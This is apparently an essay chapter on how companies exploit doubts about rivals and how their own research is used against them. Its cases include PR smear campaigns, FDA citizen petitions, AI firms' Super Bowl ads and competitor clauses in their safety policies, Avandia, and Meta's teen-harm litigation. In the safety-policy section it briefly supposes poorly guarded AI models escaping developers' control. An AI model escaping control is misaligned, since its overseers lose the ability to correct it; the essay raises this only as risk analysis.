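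In May 2011 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller tried to place critical stories about Social Circle, a Google service that used people's online connections to supplement search results. The firm's employee John Mercurio asked the privacy blogger Christopher Soghoian to write an article accusing Google of a "sweeping violation of user privacy", as Ortutay (2011) reported in *Facebook-Google rivalry intensifies with PR fiasco*. Mercurio refused to name his client, so Soghoian published their emails. *USA Today*, which the firm had also approached, ran a story about the firm's campaign, and the journalist Dan Lyons worked out that the client was Facebook.

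Facebook denied authorising a smear campaign and said it had wanted people to look into how Google collected their data. Burson-Marsteller replied that Facebook had asked to stay anonymous because it was only drawing attention to public information. The firm conceded that it should have declined the job on those terms, in a statement given in full in Olivarez-Giles (2011), *Burson-Marsteller says it shouldn't have pitched negative Google stories secretly for Facebook*.

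The argument about public information has some merit, because a reporter can check a public fact no matter who points it out. But a reporter who knew who the client was could also have asked how Facebook handled the same kind of data. Marc Rotenberg, who ran a privacy group, told Ortutay that there were far more pressing privacy problems than Social Circle, including Facebook's tendency to get people to share more than they realised.

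Eleven years later Facebook's parent company, Meta, hired the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory to turn Americans against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app that was taking its young users. The *Washington Post* obtained internal emails, and its report appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022). In one email, a director wrote that the firm needed to convey that "while Meta is the current punching bag, TikTok is the real threat". A colleague also wanted to suggest that legislators and state attorneys general should not focus on the bills then under discussion. In other emails, staff asked for political reporters who could serve as a "back channel" and for local stories about dangerous TikTok trends. One staff member's "dream" was a headline calling TikTok the most harmful social media space for children.

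Targeted Victory kept a shared document called "Bad TikTok Clips" and encouraged local operatives to promote the stories in it. One was about "devious licks", a challenge in which students vandalised their schools. The vandalism was real, but rumours of the challenge had first spread on Facebook. Another was about a challenge to slap a teacher. That challenge did not exist on TikTok and had also begun as a rumour on Facebook. The firm also helped place opinion articles and letters, including one in the *Denver Post* from a "concerned" new parent.

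Meta's spokesman defended the campaign by saying that all platforms, including TikTok, should face scrutiny in keeping with their success. Some of the material raised reasonable questions about TikTok's ownership and practices. But false alarms harm people outside the rivalry. According to *The lesson Facebook won't learn*, TikTok told Platformer that its safety staff had spent weeks looking for the challenges. The president of a national teachers' union complained that Facebook had terrified teachers, students and parents.

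When a paid letter campaign is exposed, readers lose evidence they thought they had. Suppose a newspaper reader thinks there is a 50% chance that TikTok is unusually bad for children. If parents are four times as likely to write a worried letter when this is true as when it is false, one letter should raise the reader's estimate to 80%. But a firm paid to arrange such letters will arrange them whether the claim is true or false, so a letter from its campaign should leave the estimate at 50%.

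The exposed sponsor also becomes a better news story than the original complaint, because a secret smear campaign is easier to understand than a complaint about Social Circle. The sponsor then has to answer for its own record on the same subject, and it and its agency may start blaming each other. In *Facebook and PR Agency Spar Over Anti-Google Smear Campaign*, Lyons (2011) quoted a Facebook official who called Burson-Marsteller "inept". The damage can also last, as when the Associated Press (2022) began its report on the TikTok campaign by recalling the one against Google.

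The accusations may still be true, and readers can easily overcorrect by dismissing them. These cases also don't show that hidden attacks usually fail, because the successful ones stay hidden. Public relations executives told Lyons that companies run negative campaigns against competitors all the time, and that the clumsiness of the 2011 campaign was what surprised them.

### Safety petitions against generic drugs

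A drug maker can take its doubts about a competitor directly to the regulator. In the United States, other companies can sell generic versions of a branded drug once its patents and other legal protections no longer block them. They must show the FDA that their version is bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the same amount of the active ingredient to the same place in the body at the same rate, but they do not have to repeat the original trials. *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) reports that a brand loses 45% to 90% of its market share within a year of a generic's arrival.

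Anyone may file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refrain from an action. A brand-name drug company can use one to argue that a generic drug awaiting approval needs further tests. The FDA must address the petition's merits, which may require several teams of specialists. A 2007 law requires the agency to answer petitions against pending generics within a fixed period, now 150 days. It also bars the agency from delaying a generic because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health.

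Carrier and Minniti examined the 124 petitions of this kind filed from 2011 to 2015. They counted 118 petitioners, 108 of them (92%) brand companies. Of the 109 decisions the FDA had made, they classed 100 (92%) as denials and nine as grants. The denials include 17 mixed rulings in which they judged that the FDA had refused everything important. The FDA denied the other 83 petitions outright, which is 76% of its decisions.

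The timing also suggests that some companies wanted delay. Bayer filed a petition about Mirena, a contraceptive device, one day before its patent expired. Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, withdrew a petition after 79 days and filed another on the same subject, which kept the matter before the FDA for a total of 191 days. The FDA denied 98% of petitions filed within six months of the end of a patent or other legal protection.

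A company can lose nearly every petition and still profit. A drug with sales of $1 billion a year brings in about $2.7 million a day. If generics would take half of that, each day of delay is worth almost $1.4 million in sales, and a 138-day delay is worth about $190 million. Even a 5% chance of such a delay would be worth more than $9 million, probably far more than the petition costs. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017) similarly estimates that a few months' delay can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars.

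It is less clear how often petitions delay approvals. The FDA counted only nine petitions that did so from fiscal 2008 to 2015, affecting ten approvals. Eight of the ten approvals were for ordinary generics, which were delayed by 9 to 138 days. Carrier and Minniti suspected that the true number was higher, because the FDA had approved six generics on the same day it denied a petition against them, and another 17 in the same month. The timing suggests delay, but the FDA may have finished both reviews together because they involve the same scientific questions.

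The tactic has become much rarer. Companies and others filed 37 of these petitions in 2013 but only four in fiscal 2023, when none delayed an approval, according to the FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*. The FDA thinks its 2019 guidance may have helped. Under that guidance, the agency intends to refer a company to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, if it finds that a petition's main purpose was delay. Of the 265 petitions resolved from fiscal 2008 to 2023, the FDA denied 71%, granted 4% and gave mixed rulings on 22%, while petitioners withdrew the rest.

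Some petitions are sound. In 2011 two drug companies asked the FDA not to approve products containing the painkiller oxycodone unless their active ingredient met limits on certain impurities that might damage DNA. The FDA had been trying to reduce these impurities since 2002. It agreed to require either the limits or toxicology studies, but refused the request for additional stability tests. A competitor may well know enough chemistry to spot a problem that patients and doctors would miss, and barring companies with a financial interest from petitioning would block such warnings.

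But the flawed petitions take up the same reviewers' time. The deadline forces the FDA to put petitions against pending generics ahead of other work, including petitions about the safety of drugs already on sale.

### Advertising trustworthiness

A company can also exploit distrust of a competitor without mentioning any accident. During the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026, Anthropic ran satirical commercials in which people asked for personal advice and got a sales pitch in the middle of the answer. The commercials had headlines such as "Betrayal" and "Deception", and the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." OpenAI was planning to sell advertising in ChatGPT, but Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, insisted that the campaign was not about any other company, as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*.

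Altman called the commercials "funny" but "clearly dishonest", and said OpenAI would never place ads the way they showed. He added that Anthropic sold "an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI wanted to reach billions of people who could not pay for a subscription. OpenAI's own Super Bowl commercial promoted its coding tool, Codex, with a cheerful message about people building things.

In its commercials, Anthropic asked viewers to imagine a future betrayal by a competitor, which Altman could only answer with a promise. Neither company was arguing about a safety incident. The commercials contained one useful, checkable fact, Anthropic's commitment to keep advertising out of Claude, but viewers learned nothing about which chatbot gave safer advice.

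This kind of advertising is expensive, and Goldman reports that Anthropic spent millions. It also encourages people to hold the advertiser to a higher standard. Anthropic put up billboards in San Francisco in May 2025 promising "AI that you can trust", so breaking a promise would be especially embarrassing.

### Permission to relax safeguards

Sixteen days after the Super Bowl, Anthropic dropped one of its best-known promises, to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, since 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the change. Semafor quoted an Anthropic executive explaining that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

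Other companies had already made some safeguards depend on their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies explicitly or implicitly used competitors' models as a baseline for risk: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Under the April 2025 version, if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its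 safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra.

Anthropic has loosened its wording on when it would relax its safety rules. In 2023 it said it would do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it said it might do so if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

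The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 separates the measures that Anthropic expects to take whatever its competitors do from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan includes keeping its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. It "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but undertakes to stay in line with them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Under the earlier clause, Anthropic had to meet a strict standard by default, but a competitor's carelessness could release it from that standard.

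Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer paused alone, it could leave the least careful ones to set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet. OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards can do less good when a competitor's model offers the same dangerous help without them. This argument is fairly strong for deliberate misuse, because one chatbot's refusal achieves little if a terrorist can get the same instructions from another.

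The argument is much weaker for accidents, as Williams and colleagues point out, because accidents increase as more people are exposed. Suppose weak safeguards cause one death a year for every million users. A careless company with 20 million users would cause 20 deaths, and a competitor with 900 million users that copied it would cause 900 more. OpenAI's clause doesn't cover harms such as suicide, but similar arithmetic applies to misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. If each of two poorly guarded models independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

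It is also hard to confirm that a competitor's safeguards are weaker. In May 2025 Anthropic could not yet tell whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold, and it knows far less about models it did not build. Good safeguards sometimes fail, so an accident does not prove that a competitor's safeguards were weak. A company judging the accident would still be tempted to treat it as evidence of weakness, and would save money by concluding that the competitor was careless. Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which one careless developer sets the standard for everyone else.

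The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic's promise to pause was valuable only because it would bind the company even when pausing hurt it, which would most likely happen when competitors were racing ahead. This weakens the reply that an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it would abandon under pressure.

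### What the public learns

All these methods depend on raising a doubt faster than anyone can settle it. A rumour about slapping teachers takes a minute to pass on, but TikTok's staff spent weeks looking for the videos. The FDA may need five months to answer a petition. So a company can benefit from an accusation before anyone finds out whether it is true, and even an accurate accusation can succeed because of its timing.

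The public learns most when the accuser is named and someone with access to the facts has to answer. A drug petition meets both conditions, because the petitioner is named and the FDA publishes a reasoned ruling. Even a petition filed purely for delay may give patients better information about a generic, although the delay may also keep prices higher for months. Edison attacked Westinghouse openly, so Westinghouse could rebut him, and the attacks drew attention to wires that were killing people. Hidden campaigns are the worst for public knowledge, because readers cannot allow for a motive they don't know about, and when a campaign is exposed, they doubt its sound criticisms along with the invented ones.

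OpenAI's competitor clause could give customers a comparison of companies' safeguards, which they rarely get. If the company ever used the clause as written, it would have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards and share evidence that they were still stronger than the competitor's. The competitor would have good reason to check that evidence and publish any mistakes.

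## When a company's own research is used against it

A company usually knows more about its product than any competitor or campaigner. Drug companies run trials on thousands of patients and social media companies survey their users, so the best evidence that a product does harm may be in its maker's own files. If bad results reach outsiders through publication, a leak or a lawsuit, critics can quote them against the company. The company then has to decide whether to keep studying the harm, and others in the industry can see how much the last study damaged it.

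Suppose a company thinks only about money. Before studying a possible harm, it would estimate:

expected cost of a study = chance it finds harm × chance the result gets out × extra loss if it does

The extra loss is the amount beyond what the harm would have cost the company anyway. With a 30% chance of finding harm, a 50% chance that the result gets out and an extra loss of $400 million, the study's expected cost is $60 million. If early knowledge of the harm would save the company only $40 million, skipping the study is cheaper, even if users would gain far more from it than the company lost. A law that requires the study takes away that choice. Drug companies can't sell a new drug without running trials, while social media companies can mostly decide what to study.

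### Avandia's trials go online

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) for hiding trials of its antidepressant Paxil. He alleged that the trials suggested Paxil did not work in children and teenagers and might make some of them suicidal. GSK settled that August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its drug trials online.

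Some of those summaries were about rosiglitazone, which GSK had sold since 1999 as Avandia, a treatment for type 2 diabetes. The FDA had approved Avandia because it lowered blood sugar. Heart disease and strokes cause most deaths among people with diabetes, but the early trials were too small to show what Avandia did to the heart. European regulators had asked in 2000 for a long-term trial of its effects on the heart, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of Avandia's drug class. That trial, RECORD, was still running in 2007.

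Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic who had co-written an early warning about Vioxx, went through the trial summaries on GSK's website with the statistician Kathy Wolski. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) combined 42 trials, 35 of which they had first found on that site. No journal had published 26 of the trials, so without the website they would have had only 16.

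### Thirteen extra heart attacks

A meta-analysis combines trials that are too small to answer a question on their own, but simply adding up all their patients can give the wrong answer. In these trials, 86 of the 15,560 patients assigned to Avandia had a heart attack (0.55%), against 72 of the 12,283 in the control groups (0.59%), which makes Avandia look slightly safer. But the trials differed in the share of patients they assigned to Avandia. One large trial recorded many heart attacks because it followed people for years, and two-thirds of its patients were in the control group. This raised the control total for reasons unrelated to Avandia.

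Nissen and Wolski therefore used the Peto method, which compares patients only with others in the same trial. For each trial, one works out how many heart attacks the Avandia group would have had if the drug made no difference. Suppose 200 of a trial's 300 patients took Avandia, and three patients had heart attacks. One would expect two of the three to be on Avandia. If all three were, the excess is one. The method then adds up the excesses and divides by the total variance, a measure of how much the counts would vary by chance:

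ln(odds ratio) = sum of (observed − expected) ÷ sum of variances

The odds of a heart attack are the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one. When an event is this rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the risks. Nissen and Wolski found an odds ratio of 1.43, or about 43% more heart attacks on Avandia. The 95% confidence interval was 1.03 to 1.98, so the data were compatible with anything from a 3% increase to nearly a doubling. For death from cardiovascular causes, the ratio was 1.64, but the interval was 0.98 to 2.74, so chance could explain the increase.

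The case against Avandia rested on about 13 more heart attacks than expected among nearly 28,000 patients, a figure calculated from the confidence interval for heart attacks, which implies a total variance of about 36. If independent doctors had struck out three or four of the heart attacks in the Avandia groups as misdiagnoses, the result would no longer have been statistically significant. Most of the trials had no such check. Nissen and Wolski acknowledged this, and that they could not tell when the heart attacks happened because they had GSK's summaries rather than each patient's data.

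Critics also objected to the statistics. Nissen and Wolski left out six trials in which nobody had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular causes, because the Peto method can't use them. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that with other statistical corrections, which it calls arguably more appropriate, the increase in heart attacks was no longer significant. Dropouts may also have biased the result. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later set of 54 Avandia trials. In 66% of them, control patients dropped out at a higher rate than Avandia patients. Researchers who follow the control group for less time tend to count fewer of its heart attacks.

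Still, *Rosiglitazone*, a re-analysis that tested how far the result depended on the method, notes that meta-analyses by GSK, the FDA and several independent groups supported the original finding. GSK publicly disputed Nissen and Wolski's study, but in August 2006 it had given the FDA its own meta-analysis, which put the increase in heart problems caused by poor blood supply at 31%. A Senate investigation later published an email in which GSK's head of research wrote that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all reached similar estimates.

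Nissen had also worked on trials funded by seven drug companies, including GSK's main competitor, Takeda, which made the similar drug Actos. The article disclosed this and said he had the companies pay his consulting fees to charity. It also compared Avandia unfavourably with Actos, which had done fairly well in a large trial of its effects on the heart. Because Nissen and Wolski had printed the heart attack count for every trial, anyone could check their analysis.

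### The fall of Avandia and the trouble with Actos

GSK's shares fell by about 8% on the day the study came out in May 2007. In July the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that Avandia increased the risk of heart problems, but 22 to 1 to keep it on sale. Avandia's annual sales fell from about $3 billion in 2006 to $1.2 billion in 2009.

Takeda gained many of the patients, although its drug, Actos, also came under some suspicion. In August 2007 the FDA required both drugs to carry its most prominent warning, about heart failure. But Takeda could cite its large heart trial, whereas Pfizer had been unable to cite one for Celebrex in 2004. Actos sales reached about $4.5 billion in the year to March 2011, more than a quarter of Takeda's revenue.

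The FDA's rules then helped Takeda. In September 2010 European regulators suspended Avandia, and the FDA restricted it to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other drugs, including Takeda's Actos. One reason was a study of about 227,000 older Americans, in which patients on Avandia had more strokes, heart failure and deaths than those on Actos.

By then RECORD had finished. Among its 4,447 patients, those on Avandia were no more likely than the others to go to hospital or die because of cardiovascular disease, although more of them developed heart failure. An FDA reviewer argued that the people running the trial had missed or misjudged cases, so the agency had GSK pay for an independent re-examination at Duke University. After Duke's researchers reached much the same result, the FDA announced in November 2013 that it would lift most of the restrictions, but few doctors went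 back to prescribing the drug.

New data had already changed part of the 2007 finding. When *Rosiglitazone* added RECORD's interim results to the original trials, the odds ratio for cardiovascular death fell from 1.64 to 1.08 and was far from statistically significant. For heart attacks it fell only to 1.35, with a confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.75. In 2020 Joshua Wallach and colleagues at Yale reexamined the question using individual patients' data, which GSK had begun sharing with researchers in 2013. They found heart attacks that the old summaries had missed, and a 33% increase in the odds of serious heart problems overall. For heart attacks alone, the increase was smaller and not significant.

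GSK's published data made the attack possible and let others correct it, more than once and in both directions. Avandia probably does carry some risk to the heart, but less than many patients must have feared in 2007. The FDA took six years to change its rules to reflect the correction, and by then GSK had lost most of its Avandia business.

GSK had not been fully open, either. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to failing to give the FDA some safety data about Avandia, as part of a $3 billion settlement that covered several drugs.

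In the heart trial that had made Actos look safer than Avandia, 14 patients on Actos had developed bladder tumours, compared with six on placebo. The FDA warned of a possible link to bladder cancer in June 2011, and France suspended the drug. In 2014 a Louisiana jury ordered Takeda and its partner Eli Lilly to pay $9 billion in punitive damages, which the judge cut to about $37 million. The next year Takeda agreed to pay up to $2.4 billion to settle thousands of other claims. A ten-year study then found no statistically significant link, though the FDA kept its warning.

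The judge in Louisiana had also found that Takeda failed to preserve employees' files, and she let the jury hold that against the company. Although courts can punish a company for destroying evidence, they can rarely do so for not running a study.

### The Instagram slides

Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021, copied thousands of internal documents, including research on teenagers, and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them that September. The most damaging story was about Instagram, which Facebook owns. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

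The leaked studies included interviews and discussion groups with 40 teenagers, a survey of about 2,500 in the United States and Britain, and a survey of more than 22,000 Instagram users in six countries. The company's researchers asked users which problems they had recently experienced and how Instagram had affected each one. Of the teenage girls who reported body image problems, about 32% said Instagram had made the problems worse, 46% said it had made no difference and 22% said it had made them better.

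The slide had therefore omitted that its figure of a third applied only to girls who already had a body image problem. If 40% of girls had such a problem, Instagram would be making it worse for about 13% of all girls.

A larger weakness was that the surveys asked teenagers to judge Instagram's effect on them. A girl who feels worse after an hour on Instagram may be right to blame it, or she may have opened the app because she was already unhappy. She may also fail to notice a slow effect, so the surveys could have understated the harm as easily as overstated it. To measure the effect, researchers would have needed to compare girls who used Instagram with similar girls who did not, preferably by assigning them at random.

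Facebook replied on 26 September that for 11 of 12 problems, all but body image, teenage girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. The complaint about selective quotation was fair, but the reply relied on the same kind of self-report. If girls can't reliably judge whether Instagram worsens their body image, their reports that it relieves their loneliness are unreliable too. Facebook published two of the slide decks, with notes explaining what its researchers should have written, but not the underlying data, so outsiders could not redo the analysis as they had with Avandia.

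The day after its reply, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. That evening Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to staff that if companies were attacked for studying their effects, everyone would learn that it was safer not to look.

Legislators, competitors and prosecutors all used the slides. Two senators on the subcommittee wrote the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House did not take it up before that Congress ended. At a hearing three weeks after Haugen's, an executive from Snap, the company behind Snapchat, described its app as an antidote to social media. Senator Richard Blumenthal answered that being different from Facebook was not a defence. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that month, soon had Targeted Victory directing parents' fears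 towards TikTok.

Prosecutors took longer, but they could demand documents that Haugen had not copied. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, traces the states' case to an investigation that a bipartisan group of attorneys general began after the *Journal*'s stories. Dozens of states sued in 2023.

### Did Meta stop looking?

After the leak, Meta limited which employees could see some internal discussions of sensitive subjects. Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two former Meta researchers who had studied virtual reality there, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that company lawyers had also screened, altered and sometimes blocked studies of children's safety. Virtual reality was a sensitive subject because many users were younger than Meta's rules allowed. A study that recorded this could have been evidence that Meta was collecting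 young children's data illegally.

Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a mother told researchers that her sons did not meet strangers in virtual reality. Her teenage son then told them that adults had sexually propositioned his little brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn testified that his superiors had the recording and notes deleted.

Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, some of them on young people's safety. It also pointed out that privacy law can require a company to delete data on children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. That requirement could explain a deleted recording, but not lawyers telling researchers to avoid certain subjects, if they did so. The number of approved studies also doesn't show how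 many proposals Meta refused, or how many researchers never proposed a study because they expected a refusal.

In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege, which normally keeps legal advice secret, to withhold communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers to limit or change findings about teenagers. She had seen some of the advice and found it serious enough to override the privilege. Meta called the discussions routine and denied that it had destroyed any findings.

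School districts suing Meta and its competitors cited Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey company Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The districts allege in their court filing that Meta then stopped the work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that Meta would look like a tobacco company that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet.

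Meta said that people who expect to feel better without Facebook will report that they do. LegalReader quotes its spokesman, Andy Stone, describing the study as a pilot to find out whether researchers could overcome these "expectation effects". He said Meta ended it because they could not. The problem is real, since nobody can give up Facebook without knowing it, but Fast Company reports that some of the staff rejected this explanation at the time. A company also learns more from an imperfect experiment than from a survey that asks teenagers what Instagram does to them.

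Two other facts make Mercury weaker evidence of concealment than the filing suggests. First, economists had already published a similar finding. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American users to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections and found a small improvement in their well-being. Second, Meta later worked with outside academics on a much larger experiment on the same question, with about 35,000 users who agreed to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. The 2025 paper reported that those who stayed away for six weeks became slightly happier and less anxious or depressed than those who stayed away for one. Meta had agreed in advance that the academics would have the final say over what they published.

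So Meta allowed some bad news about its products to come out, but the districts found the contrast with what it told others more damaging. They allege that Meta told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury covered Facebook's users in general, so that answer could be literally true and still misleading. The documents behind the filing were not public in late 2025, and Meta was asking the court to strike them, saying it objected to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

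Mercury also isn't evidence that the 2021 leak led Meta to avoid researching harms, because Meta ended the project before the leak. The virtual reality testimony and the Washington ruling are better evidence for that.

### Internal research in front of juries

In March 2026, two juries considered what Meta knew. American law generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, so plaintiffs focused on the design of the products and the companies' statements about them. Internal research is especially useful for this kind of claim. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the company knew or should have known of a danger. To prove deception, a state can show that the company told the public something different from what its researchers had told its executives.

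New Mexico accused Meta of deceiving the public about the dangers to children on its platforms, and on 24 March a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million. Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reported that the jurors had concluded Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million, mostly to treat young people. He also ordered Meta to improve how it detects young users and to report on its progress twice a year. He refused to make it verify every child's age because federal privacy law was an obstacle for children under 13 and he thought it unfair to impose the rule on Meta alone. Meta said it would appeal.

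The $942 million total equaled about six days of Meta's 2025 profit. The company's shares fell less than half a percent after the August ruling, though investors may have expected worse.

A Los Angeles jury reached its verdict a day after New Mexico's. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Her lawyers told the jury about Project MYST, a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents. It had found little connection between parental supervision and how well teenagers controlled their use of social media. That undercut the argument that parents could manage the problem with Meta's tools. But such a survey cannot prove that supervision doesn't work, because parents may supervise most closely the children who are already struggling.

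The jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million, plus $3 million in punitive damages. Meta maintained that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused both companies a new trial in June, that Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, and that YouTube said it planned to appeal too.

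Six million dollars is trivial to either company, but more than 3,300 similar cases were pending in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court, according to The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). Meta had agreed in May to settle the first of the school districts' cases.

The states' case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Their claims relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profit before safety. Ortutay reports that Meta had put the possible penalties at up to $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts considered unlikely or even impossible. Eight days into the trial, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for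 up to $17.1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas settled separately for over $1 billion. Florida's attorney general did not join because he thought the terms were too weak. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

Under the settlement, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) also lists a ban on showing these users like counts and an order against further misleading statements about safety features.

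Meta also used the settlement to pressure its competitors. In its announcement, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to accept the same limits, arguing that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". Meta owes about $5.3 billion of the roughly $18 billion only if those two companies adopt a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pays a matching amount. The states therefore have a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. The argument about teenagers switching apps is sensible, but it also serves Meta's interests, since Meta would otherwise lose their time to TikTok.

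### Whether exposure discourages research

Zuckerberg's prediction has some support. The former researchers said Meta's lawyers became more involved in sensitive studies after the leak. The 2026 cases gave every company a reason to follow Meta's example, because juries and attorneys general relied on evidence of what Meta knew, and a company with fewer studies would have given them less of it. Insurance Journal observed that the school districts' allegations against TikTok, Google and Snap were generally less detailed than those against Meta. That may be because those companies behaved better or because they put less in writing.

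Yet Meta already had the body image findings in 2019. It kept working on an Instagram for younger children until two weeks after the *Journal* published them. It introduced stricter accounts for teenagers in 2024, after dozens of states had sued, and accepted a night-time block during a trial. Legislation may also have played a part. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes the children's campaigner James Steyer, who attributes the settlement to both the trial evidence and a pending California bill. The sequence fits the view that Meta acted on its research mainly once others had it.

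But the exposure of its research did not always lead Meta to the right changes. Meta had tested hiding like counts, and its researchers told Zuckerberg in 2020 that this had not improved users' overall well-being. The settlement included hidden like counts anyway, perhaps because the change is easy to explain to parents. It also relies on parental controls, which Project MYST gave some reason to doubt.

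Publicity can force a company to act on harm it has already found, while making it less willing to look for more. It should discourage research most where research is optional, and the aftermath of the controversy over GSK's diabetes drug Avandia fits this. GSK could not respond by giving up trials, because it needed them to sell drugs. In December 2008 the FDA also told makers of new diabetes drugs to show that the drugs did not unacceptably raise the risk of heart disease. One of the resulting trials found in 2015 that empagliflozin cut cardiovascular deaths by 38% in high-risk patients, a benefit its makers might otherwise not have discovered for years.

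No comparable rule covers American social media companies in general, but the settlement requires Meta to regularly evaluate how often teenagers have harmful experiences and to share consenting users' data with an independent research foundation. An outside auditor will check its compliance for five years. The foundation could run better studies than the surveys Haugen leaked, although users who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse.

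However, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. This makes an honest audit less risky for Meta, since competitors and plaintiffs will find it harder to use the results. But parents won't see the reports, and outside researchers won't be able to catch the auditor's mistakes as they did with Avandia.

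## How campaigners, legislators and governments use an incident

The states that sued Meta relied on existing laws. Passing a new law is harder, because legislatures have little time and most bills never get a vote. A serious incident can revive a neglected bill. A government can also issue an order without the legislature, as the US government did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models.

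### Why some incidents lead to laws

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that moves a neglected problem onto the political agenda. The term comes from John Kingdon, who studied how Congress decides which issues to take up. He thought that problems, proposed solutions and the political mood develop more or less separately, and that a law becomes possible when someone joins all three. An incident supplies the problem, but somebody must already have a solution to attach to it.

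*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) defines a focusing event more strictly, as a rare, harmful event that hits a particular place or group and that officials and the public learn of at the same time. Advocates of change then argue that the event would not have happened, or would have done less damage, if the government had adopted their proposal. They have to hurry because attention fades. Their opponents try to slow the process until people start asking what the proposal would cost.

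Large disasters clearly get attention. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, for example, strongly influenced American environmental politics. Whether a law follows is much less certain, and Birkland now considers his original account incomplete. An event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it may also change nothing. Researchers can tell how much an event focused attention only from what happens afterwards, so the theory explains old laws better than it predicts new ones.

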